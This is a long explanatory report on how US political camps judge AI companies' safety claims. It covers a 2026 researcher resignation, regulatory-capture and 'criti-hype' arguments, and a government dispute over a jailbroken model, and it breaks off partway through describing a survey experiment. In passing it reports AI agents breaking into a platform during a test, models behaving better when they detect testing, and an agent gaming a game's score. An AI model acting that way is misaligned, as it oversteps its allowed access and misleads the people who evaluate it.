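# How political positions shape expert and public judgements of AI companies' safety claims

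## What AI companies say about safety and who judges it

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, warn that future systems could escape human control. They also assure customers and governments that the risks of today's systems are low or under control. Both are safety claims, meaning public statements by a lab about how dangerous or safe its AI is. Few people can inspect a frontier model themselves, so most judge a safety claim partly by their opinion of the company making it. In the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, those opinions mix with party loyalty, views on regulation and older disputes about the power of technology firms.

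### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, and a self-improving version would help design its successors. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that competitive pressure overwhelms the safety work at both labs, though he did not call that work fake. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

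The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. Alignment means making AI systems do what their developers intend. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), discusses this remark alongside Amodei's plan to keep building.

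*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and paddo counted 169 million views by 13 September. X counts views, and one person can account for several. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared the posts with two earlier resignation announcements. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg thought that public anger over data centres had made people more receptive to Coxon's warning. He also pointed to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep meeting it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as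 a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence that Coxon was right.

Some people, including Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, took the episode as a sincere warning. Christiano said the same week that "most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Others saw it as fear marketing weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* found that this view was widespread. A third group, including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, saw a push for regulation. Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

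### Kinds of safety claim

People who argued about the episode were often arguing about different statements, each of which needs its own evidence. Coxon, Hubinger and Anthropic between them described what models can already do, predicted what later models might do, vouched for current models and asked for new rules.

A capability claim is a checkable statement that a model can do a particular thing, such as find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Outsiders can settle it by giving the model the same task, tools and time and counting its successes. A success shows that the model has the ability, at least under test conditions, but a failure is weaker evidence because the testers may have instructed the model badly or stopped too early. Real incidents are also evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, had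 broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Marks cited break-ins of this kind as grounds for alarm, while the technology writer Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called the fallout "exceptionally limited". The two sides agreed that the break-in had happened but disputed what it meant.

Hubinger's 10% is a personal forecast, not a company estimate or a measurement, as The Next Web pointed out, and serious researchers give far lower figures. Waiting to see what happens will do little to show whose forecast was better. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and an optimist puts it at 1%. If the decade passes safely, the pessimist had given that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the optimist 0.99, so the result favours the optimist by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. If extinction occurs, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.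 Such a number can only be judged indirectly, by the quality of the reasoning behind it and the forecaster's record on nearer and more ordinary questions.

In an essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a network of hijacked computers. By September 2027 observers will be able to check whether such a swarm has appeared, although agents could be "capable" of a takeover without attempting one. Sharp quotes the passage and contrasts it with a judgement from 2019, when Amodei and other OpenAI researchers thought GPT-2, a weak model by present standards, too dangerous to release. A forecaster's past misjudgements are relevant evidence, but a single early one is weak.

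Hubinger also said in his posts that he thought the risk from present models was low, which many people who repeated the 10% left out. He was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves AI, so the 10% and the reassurance are consistent because they concern different systems. Anthropic also responded with reassurance. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic's spokesperson spoke of "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to the company's tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology.

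A single serious incident can discredit a safety claim, whereas clean results support it only by degrees. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport cites an OpenAI scan of "tens of millions" of coding-agent records that found no high-severity incident. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Ten million clean records would therefore put the rate below roughly one in three million. That is a strong result for ordinary coding work, provided the scan would have caught an incident, but it provides little evidence about the case that worries Newport, in which agents run for days without supervision and with access to hacking tools.

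Coxon described a further weakness of tests from his own work. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that models "know when they're being tested" and reason about it. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Anthropic's boast about how it compares with its rivals is even harder to check, because doing so would require detailed knowledge of every rival's safeguards.

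Evidence can inform a policy request but cannot settle it. Coxon wrote that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", while Anthropic asked for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases together. Evidence can help show whether inspectors could detect a breach, what losses a delay would cause, and whether Chinese developers would hold back as well. But the decision also depends on how much present benefit people would give up to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. Hubinger and Coxon hold much the same view of the danger, but one stayed at Anthropic and the other left. Newport does not believe that agents built on language models can by themselves become superintelligent, yet he suggests that Congress should step in, because unpredictable software with powerful tools can do great harm without being superintelligent. Darren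 Jones, a former British Treasury minister, noted that opinion ranged from fear of "the end of humanity" to talk of "marketing hype" and concluded that, either way, "governments must now step in".

Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This counts against the idea that he was promoting Anthropic for money, but he still held shares in OpenAI, whose value might also rise if investors came to believe in very powerful AI. Asked on Fox News whether he had coordinated his resignation with anyone, he said no.

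None of this bears on whether superintelligence is near or whether anyone could control it. Sharp accepts that the people giving the warnings may be well-intentioned and sincere, but thinks their forecasts are absurd. By contrast, a commentator in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, sees the episode as marketing and an attempt at regulatory capture, where a company or industry gets rules written or applied in its own interest, but still thinks the government should take the danger seriously.

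### Where labs publish claims and who can check them

Labs make most of their capability claims in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. A typical card includes test results for dangerous abilities, examples of misbehaviour and a description of the safeguards. In a risk report, which is broader, a lab argues from test results and safeguards to an overall conclusion about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. Hubinger referred to Anthropic's latest risk report when he called the present risk low. An outsider with access to the model can repeat many of the tests behind a system card, but to check a risk report they have to judge the lab's argument, often without the internal evidence behind it.

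Executives make forecasts and policy requests in essays and blog posts, which have no fixed standard of proof. In one such piece, published shortly before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards self-improving AI was risky and that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Company representatives who testify face questioners they did not choose. Several AI companies and Coxon were due to appear at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026, as the council weighed a package of AI safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Companies that sell shares to the public must also describe their risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue if it is misleading. Nolan expects Anthropic's and OpenAI's prospectuses to cover dangers that may include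 existential ones.

Posts by employees fit none of these channels. Marks began his by saying he was writing in a personal capacity, not for Anthropic. Hubinger wrote about what "we" believe in one sentence and what "I personally think" in the next, so readers could easily mistake his own figure for the company's.

Governments, independent evaluators and customers differ in how well they can check these claims. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Congress has passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, so the companies largely police themselves. Britain has a government body to check such claims, the AI Security Institute, but the Financial Times reported that it did not receive access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The Cabinet Office told City AM that the institute continued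 to work closely with Anthropic and other developers. Independent evaluators such as the non-profit METR also depend on access that a lab can limit or refuse. Customers can try a released model on their own work, so they can judge everyday capability claims well, but they cannot see the models a lab has kept back or what a public model would do without its safeguards.

### The political groups

The deregulatory right consists of politicians, investors and commentators who oppose most new AI rules. Sacks is its best-known voice on safety claims. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he left safety to the developers and said, "I think this is becoming a panic". He had accused Amodei of regulatory capture before Coxon resigned, as Fortune (2026) reported in August, and in September he sided with Trump, who had called the AI panic a hoax. The administration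 has also worked to undermine state AI rules, according to a story carried by the television station KEYT.

The populist right distrusts large technology companies and wants to restrain them. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, came close to this position when she called for a special session of Congress on AI. The Daily Wire's commentator, who falls between the two camps, suspects that Anthropic wants rules that would shut out its competitors but also doesn't want trillion-dollar companies to do as they please.

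On the left, some critics regard the companies' warnings as hype, because warning that AI could kill everyone implies that it is capable enough to do office work. They also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as plagiarism and water use. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes and rejects both charges in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Many politicians on the left instead believe the warnings, but they generally do not trust the companies to handle the danger. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Representative Pramila Jayapal wanted to shut down dangerous models and force out the executives who approve them.

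Safety researchers are a professional group more than a political one, and they work both inside and outside the AI companies. Hubinger and Marks work inside. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. People also move between the two. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research non-profit and joined its board in the week of Coxon's resignation. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. However, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, is not worried, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs his own AI company.

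These groups cross party lines, though not evenly. Lichtenberg called the political response to Coxon bipartisan, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz described the risk as "scary as hell". But only three of the 22 governors, senators and representatives who answered Coxon with calls to regulate were Republicans, according to a count that The Daily Wire repeated. The Daily Wire had reason to present the reaction as a Democratic one, but *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) also found that most of the dozens of members calling for urgent action were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. Still, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who wrote that "we need AI to flourish", joined the Democrat Ted Lieu in sponsoring a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. The senior Democrat on one House committee, meanwhile, told Solender anonymously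 that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of those who make them. The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI, partly so that their own staff would not have to learn the subject.

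## The case that warnings are a bid for favourable regulation

David Sacks and others on the deregulatory right think Anthropic warns about AI so that frightened legislators will write rules that Anthropic can afford to follow and its smaller competitors cannot. This charge of regulatory capture could be true even if nobody is lying, since a founder can sincerely fear AI and still favour the rules that cost the company least.

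### From a warning to a licence

The argument begins with a lab warning of a danger, such as a model that could help criminals break into power grids. The warning makes it look reckless to let anyone release such a model unchecked, so legislators require developers to get a licence or pass a government test first. A large lab can afford the lawyers, security staff and engineers this requires, and can wait for a decision. A start-up may run out of money first, leaving the lab that gave the warning with fewer competitors.

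The case depends largely on compliance costs that do not grow with the size of the firm. Suppose that compliance costs every developer $10 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, so it would spend about 0.015% of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half.

A duty to monitor users or withdraw unsafe models would rule out open release, however much money the developer had. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. The developer cannot watch what users do with it or recall it after somebody finds a flaw.

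In August 2026, Sacks compared any new AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices where American drivers queue for licences, and predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He objected to concentrating control of AI as well as to limiting competition. He wrote that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies believe it is "too powerful to centralize". On this view, if AI becomes as powerful as the labs predict, a rule that leaves it in the hands of a few companies and a government agency would itself be dangerous.

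The exchange had started when the investor Gavin Baker repeated a rumour on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". The remark is poor evidence of Anthropic's plans, because it is second-hand and the company denies it.

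Amodei answered that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and helped smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Kahn largely agreed. He pointed out that San Francisco regulates restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000, though he conceded that big chains probably find the rules easier to handle. Drug companies are a closer comparison with what Sacks fears, because they need approval for each new product, while restaurants can add a dish without it.

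### Sacks against Clark, October 2025

Trump had named Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his AI and crypto "czar" on 5 December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). Ten months later Sacks clashed publicly with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. On 13 October 2025 Clark published a talk, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in *Import AI 431* (2025), an issue of his newsletter.

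Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that turning on the light reveals real creatures. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was "deeply afraid". One of his reasons was a 2016 experiment in which he and Amodei watched an AI agent learn to play a boat-racing game for points. The agent drove in circles to hit the same high-scoring target, repeatedly setting itself on fire, and never finished the race. Clark thought developers still could not reliably specify what they wanted from AI. He added that AI tools had begun to write parts of their successors' code.

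Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes his claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Clark's text gives this charge some support. He wanted to tell many more people what the labs were worried about, and he observed that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". However, he asked the public to force companies like his own to disclose more, including economic data, information on child safety and details of misaligned behaviour, rather than asking for licences or government approval. Disclosure costs much less than licensing and is less likely to keep competitors out.

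Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) responded at greater length a week after Sacks's post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had backed SB 53, a Californian law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He preferred a single federal standard to differing state laws, but had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because it offered no federal alternative. The Senate rejected that ban 99 to 1.

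The exemption is a good answer for small firms, which pay nothing, but a weaker one for mid-sized challengers. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company just above the threshold would pay 2% of its revenue, while Anthropic, whose revenue was then about $7 billion, would pay 0.14%. Amodei also argued that Anthropic had no reason to hurt start-ups because tens of thousands of them were its customers. That reasoning covers only start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models, whereas the capture argument is mostly about those that train competing models.

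The two sides were divided over more than regulation. Amodei also denied that Anthropic's models had an unusual political bias, citing a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute. 404 Media reported the denial under the headline *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Amodei praised remarks on AI by the vice-president, JD Vance, while the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). An official who already regards a company as a political opponent has one more reason to disbelieve its warnings, whatever the merits of SB 53.

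Critics made the same charge against Sacks. Gizmodo noted that he had made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. Companies can also capture regulators by getting rules relaxed or blocked, so an adviser with such investments may have an interest too. On 26 March 2026 Sacks said he had used up the 130 days he could serve as a special government employee, according to Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026). He became co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology (PCAST). Taylor (2026) found in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that almost all of the council's first 13 members were current or former chief executives of major technology companies.

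### The China argument

In January 2026 Sacks warned that too much "pessimism" could make America "lose the AI race" (Bove, 2026). By August he was arguing that a regulator would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Someone who believes all of the labs' warnings could still accept this argument, because if American rules slow only American companies, the dangerous systems will still be built and a rival government will control them.

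The strength of the China argument depends on the kind of rule. A two-month test before each release makes American models two months late, but the delay does not build up if the lab can work on the next model in the meantime. A rule that slowed development by a fifth would add about 2.4 months of delay every year. The argument is therefore stronger against the industry-wide pacing that Amodei asked for in September 2026 than against the queues that Sacks complained of, unless those queues kept getting longer.

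It also depends on what China does. Kahn pointed out that Chinese law is already stricter than American law on data labelling and identifying AI-generated content, although these rules do not limit how capable a model may become. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026, Xi Jinping called for cooperation on AI safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Calling for cooperation is easy, and it leaves open whether China would let foreign inspectors check its labs.

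Amodei answered in 2025 that Washington should worry less about a state law that applied only to the largest companies, which would do little harm, than about selling American chips to Chinese data centres, which would help China catch up. He said Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies. The administration's record on chips is mixed. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, complained in June 2026 that its policy allowed exports of AI chips to China. In November it moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) noted. If chips matter as much as Amodei thinks, the United States could protect its lead with export controls and still require safety tests at home.

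### The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026 the Trump administration had to judge a lab's safety claim itself. Early that month it had issued an executive order asking companies to let the government review new models before release, but compliance was voluntary and officials had no power to approve or reject a model. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and a more capable model, Mythos 5, to a limited group. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then told the administration that it had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way round the safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking.

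The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026) reported that officials telephoned Anthropic at 1:15 pm on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models. At 5:21 pm Anthropic learned that it needed an export licence to give any foreign national access, even one living in the United States. It switched both models off for all customers. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that the government feared the models might end up with foreign military intelligence services.

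In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic played down the danger. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the government's concerns seriously enough. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem and "Dario refused". A person briefed on the conversations disputed this.

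More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic and arguing that other leading models had the same weakness, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If so, Fable 5 was not unusually dangerous, though a shared weakness can still do harm. An unnamed US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found Anthropic's first fixes inadequate and that the company then made more. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Newsday reported that Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 went only to government-approved American organisations.

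Most of this fits badly with the capture reading. Anthropic was reassuring people, not warning them, and the government's intervention left it without its best products for nearly three weeks while it was preparing to sell shares. Its reputation for caution may have hurt it. A Washington policy expert told Fox Business that the administration would naturally be tough on a company that led the conversation on safety and then seemed reluctant to deal with a safety problem. The pressure for control came from Amazon and an administration that generally opposes AI rules.

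Other parts of the episode support Sacks's case. Anthropic could send engineers to Washington, where its co-founder Tom Brown went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. Few start-ups could do the same. OpenAI soon released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described the beginnings of a system in which the government controls the release of frontier models. Anthropic also said in its protest that the government should have the power to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent process set out in law. That proposal is much closer to Sacks's "DMV for AI" than the disclosure law Anthropic had supported in 2025.

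Political hostility may also have played a part. In February, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" during a quarrel over military use of its models. Yet one week after the June order, he said it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). The restrictions on OpenAI's model suggest that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile".

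### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

Trump was inconsistent about whether AI was dangerous. On 13 September, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen but was not against some guardrails (Duster, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, 2026). The next day he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and likened it to warnings about climate change, which he also rejects (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026).

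In the same series of posts, Trump described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also took credit for having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, according to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Taking credit for preventing harm is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax, unless "hoax" refers only to the prospect of AI taking over.

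In one of those posts, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". That conflicts with the capture argument, because Sacks thinks the rules would make Anthropic richer. The two views are compatible only if the rules would first protect Anthropic from American start-ups and then ruin it in competition with China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had accepted that slowing down would have drawbacks, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and he wanted the government's help with international coordination.

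By November Trump had softened his position. When CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he called them manageable and said, "I don't mind guardrails". He was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, but not to rules that would put America in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far he would go.

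On 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. News outlets differ on what he said next. Business Standard reports that he warned against "robust" regulations, while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The second version is more compatible with American rules because it objects to international ones. But it may not be much more compatible, since in that version he also opposed "anything to control and stifle" AI.

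### What follows if the argument is sound

If Sacks is right at every step and a licensing system would protect Anthropic from competition, legislators would have a good reason to avoid that system or design it differently. But that would not tell them whether AI could escape human control. Strict drug approval also protects large drug companies from competition, but untested drugs can still kill people.

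The capture argument supports opposing all regulation only if the danger is small. Trump made that claim when he spoke of a hoax, as did Sacks when he spoke of a panic, but Anthropic's business interests are not evidence that the danger is small. If the danger is serious, the argument instead supports choosing disclosure over licensing where disclosure is enough, exempting firms too small to build the most dangerous models, and using published standards with deadlines rather than telephone calls from officials. Amodei says he wants several of these measures.

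Sacks and Trump also accept that people could misuse AI, and Sacks worries about a few companies controlling it. When Sacks called the release of Fable 5 reckless, he assumed that a model with weak safeguards could do real damage. The administration took the possibility of foreign military use seriously enough to pull a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Sacks and Trump disagree with Hubinger and Coxon about whether AI could escape human control.

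## The case that warnings are a sales pitch and a distraction

Like David Sacks, critics on the left think the warnings serve the companies. Sacks thinks they do so by producing rules that keep competitors out, while these critics think they do so by making AI sound powerful to customers and investors. The critics also say the warnings draw attention away from people AI is already hurting.

### Criti-hype

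Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Suppose a company tells advertisers that its app can change how people vote, and a critic then denounces the app for controlling elections. The critic has accepted the company's boast without checking it and given it free publicity. In *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a Vice podcast episode about Vinsel's idea, the presenter said that new technologies could ruin us all, or at least "that's what people tell you when they're selling something".

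In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, September 2026), the writer Richard Seymour applied the word to Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's support for it. Both the boast and the criticism here come from people inside the industry. Seymour doesn't doubt that the two men "really believe all they say in good faith", and notes that people in technology have talked this way for years. Early investors in OpenAI such as Elon Musk were already warning about extinction, and such fears were part of why the company was founded in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind.

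Seymour also offers a reason why people would build something they think has a 10% chance of killing everyone. "The risk is the justification", he writes, because if conscientious people don't build it, worse people will build it carelessly. On this view, fear of AI is a reason to build it faster and spend more on it.

This makes the charge harder to rebut. Alexander objects that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks these leaders invented the danger to raise their share price, but it doesn't answer Seymour, because a belief can be useful to a company even if nobody adopted it for that reason. Investors who want enormous returns will tend to back founders who believe they are building the most important machine in history, and some of those founders will also fear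 it.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make this case in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They divide believers in powerful AI into "boosters", who expect it to bring abundance, and "doomers", who fear it will bring catastrophe. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes the book's description of the two groups as "two sides of the same coin". Both groups believe that AI's development is inevitable and that AI will become autonomous and powerful. Bender and Hanna reject both beliefs.

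They also doubt the doomers' priorities. Eye magazine quotes them as saying that people worried about humanity's future should be trying to build political support for cutting carbon emissions. Instead, they see "a mad dash towards ever-larger models", which use more and more energy. This is a fair criticism of a lab that warns about AI while building bigger data centres, but not of Coxon, who left the industry and asked for a temporary ban on making models more capable.

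The book went to press in late 2024, and the events of 2026 have not changed its authors' minds. In their newsletter of 17 September 2026, Bender and colleagues described a subculture that believes it is building "a machine god", and complained that policymakers "who should know better" were falling for Big Tech's story. In Britain, the science writer Philip Ball took much the same view in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calling extinction a story that the AI industry itself had imposed.

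### Motive, effect and fact

Seymour, Bender and Hanna combine three claims that need different evidence. The first is that talk of extinction advertises the product by making it sound powerful. This is a claim about motive or, in Seymour's version, about who benefits from the belief. The second claim, about effect, is that the same talk draws attention away from present harms such as worse working conditions, surveillance and energy use. The third is a factual claim that AI systems cannot have the goals that the warnings ascribe to them. Any one of these could be true and the others false. For example, a company might advertise itself by warning of a real danger, and a sincere warning might still distract people.

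The advertising claim has some direct support. In July 2026 Anthropic ran a commercial about asking "hard questions" about AI, which Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, took as an allusion to human extinction. Anthropic evidently did not think the subject would put customers off, but by advertising its willingness to ask hard questions, it may have been selling trustworthiness more than power. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, more cautiously claims that a warning can "double as" a pitch, which means it may still be sincere.

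If warnings sold AI, one would expect most of the companies that sell it to warn of its dangers. In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed statements by the heads of the largest technology companies. He reported in The Obsolete Newsletter that Elon Musk was the only current one to say explicitly that AI could cause extinction. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AI matching humans across the board. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which has perhaps gained more from the boom than any other company, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Lovely also found that Sam Altman of OpenAI talked less about extinction as the company came closer to profitability. One reader replied that a cynic would do exactly this, using the danger to attract money and support, then playing it down once safety became expensive. Lovely largely agreed that this might have happened at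 OpenAI, though he guessed that Altman had believed his early warnings.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics think that hype about AI contributes to present harms as well as distracting from them. Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) examines the damage AI is already doing in areas such as health, education and war. According to the magazine's summary, he argues that exaggerating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it where it is not ready and to believe its output when it is wrong. If so, a warning that makes AI sound almost all-powerful could lead a doctor or a military officer to trust it too much.

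The boldest version of the distraction claim concerns legislators. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who works for the research and campaigning group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies play up a future danger to make present ones look small. Kayser-Bril describes this as the reverse of the tobacco industry's strategy. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met in New York and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research.

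Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union's AI Act. In early 2023, the politicians negotiating it were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and information pollution. In March, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its wording that September and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

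Kayser-Bril's theory predicts this order of events, but von der Leyen could have wanted a weaker Act for other reasons, such as helping European companies compete. He cites no document in which an executive describes the strategy, and he thinks executives probably noticed what worked rather than agreed on a plan.

Other critics point to funding and to what researchers talk about. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) notes that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment. This spending distracts from present harms only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to them, and a donor who fears extinction might have given it to another cause. When an audience member said that researchers already knew about risks such as chatbot addiction, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci answered, "I don't really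 see these discussions", according to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*. She kept hearing about mass unemployment and extinction instead.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists from the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

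They divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. If the distraction claim were right, people who had read about extinction should have given immediate harms lower ratings.

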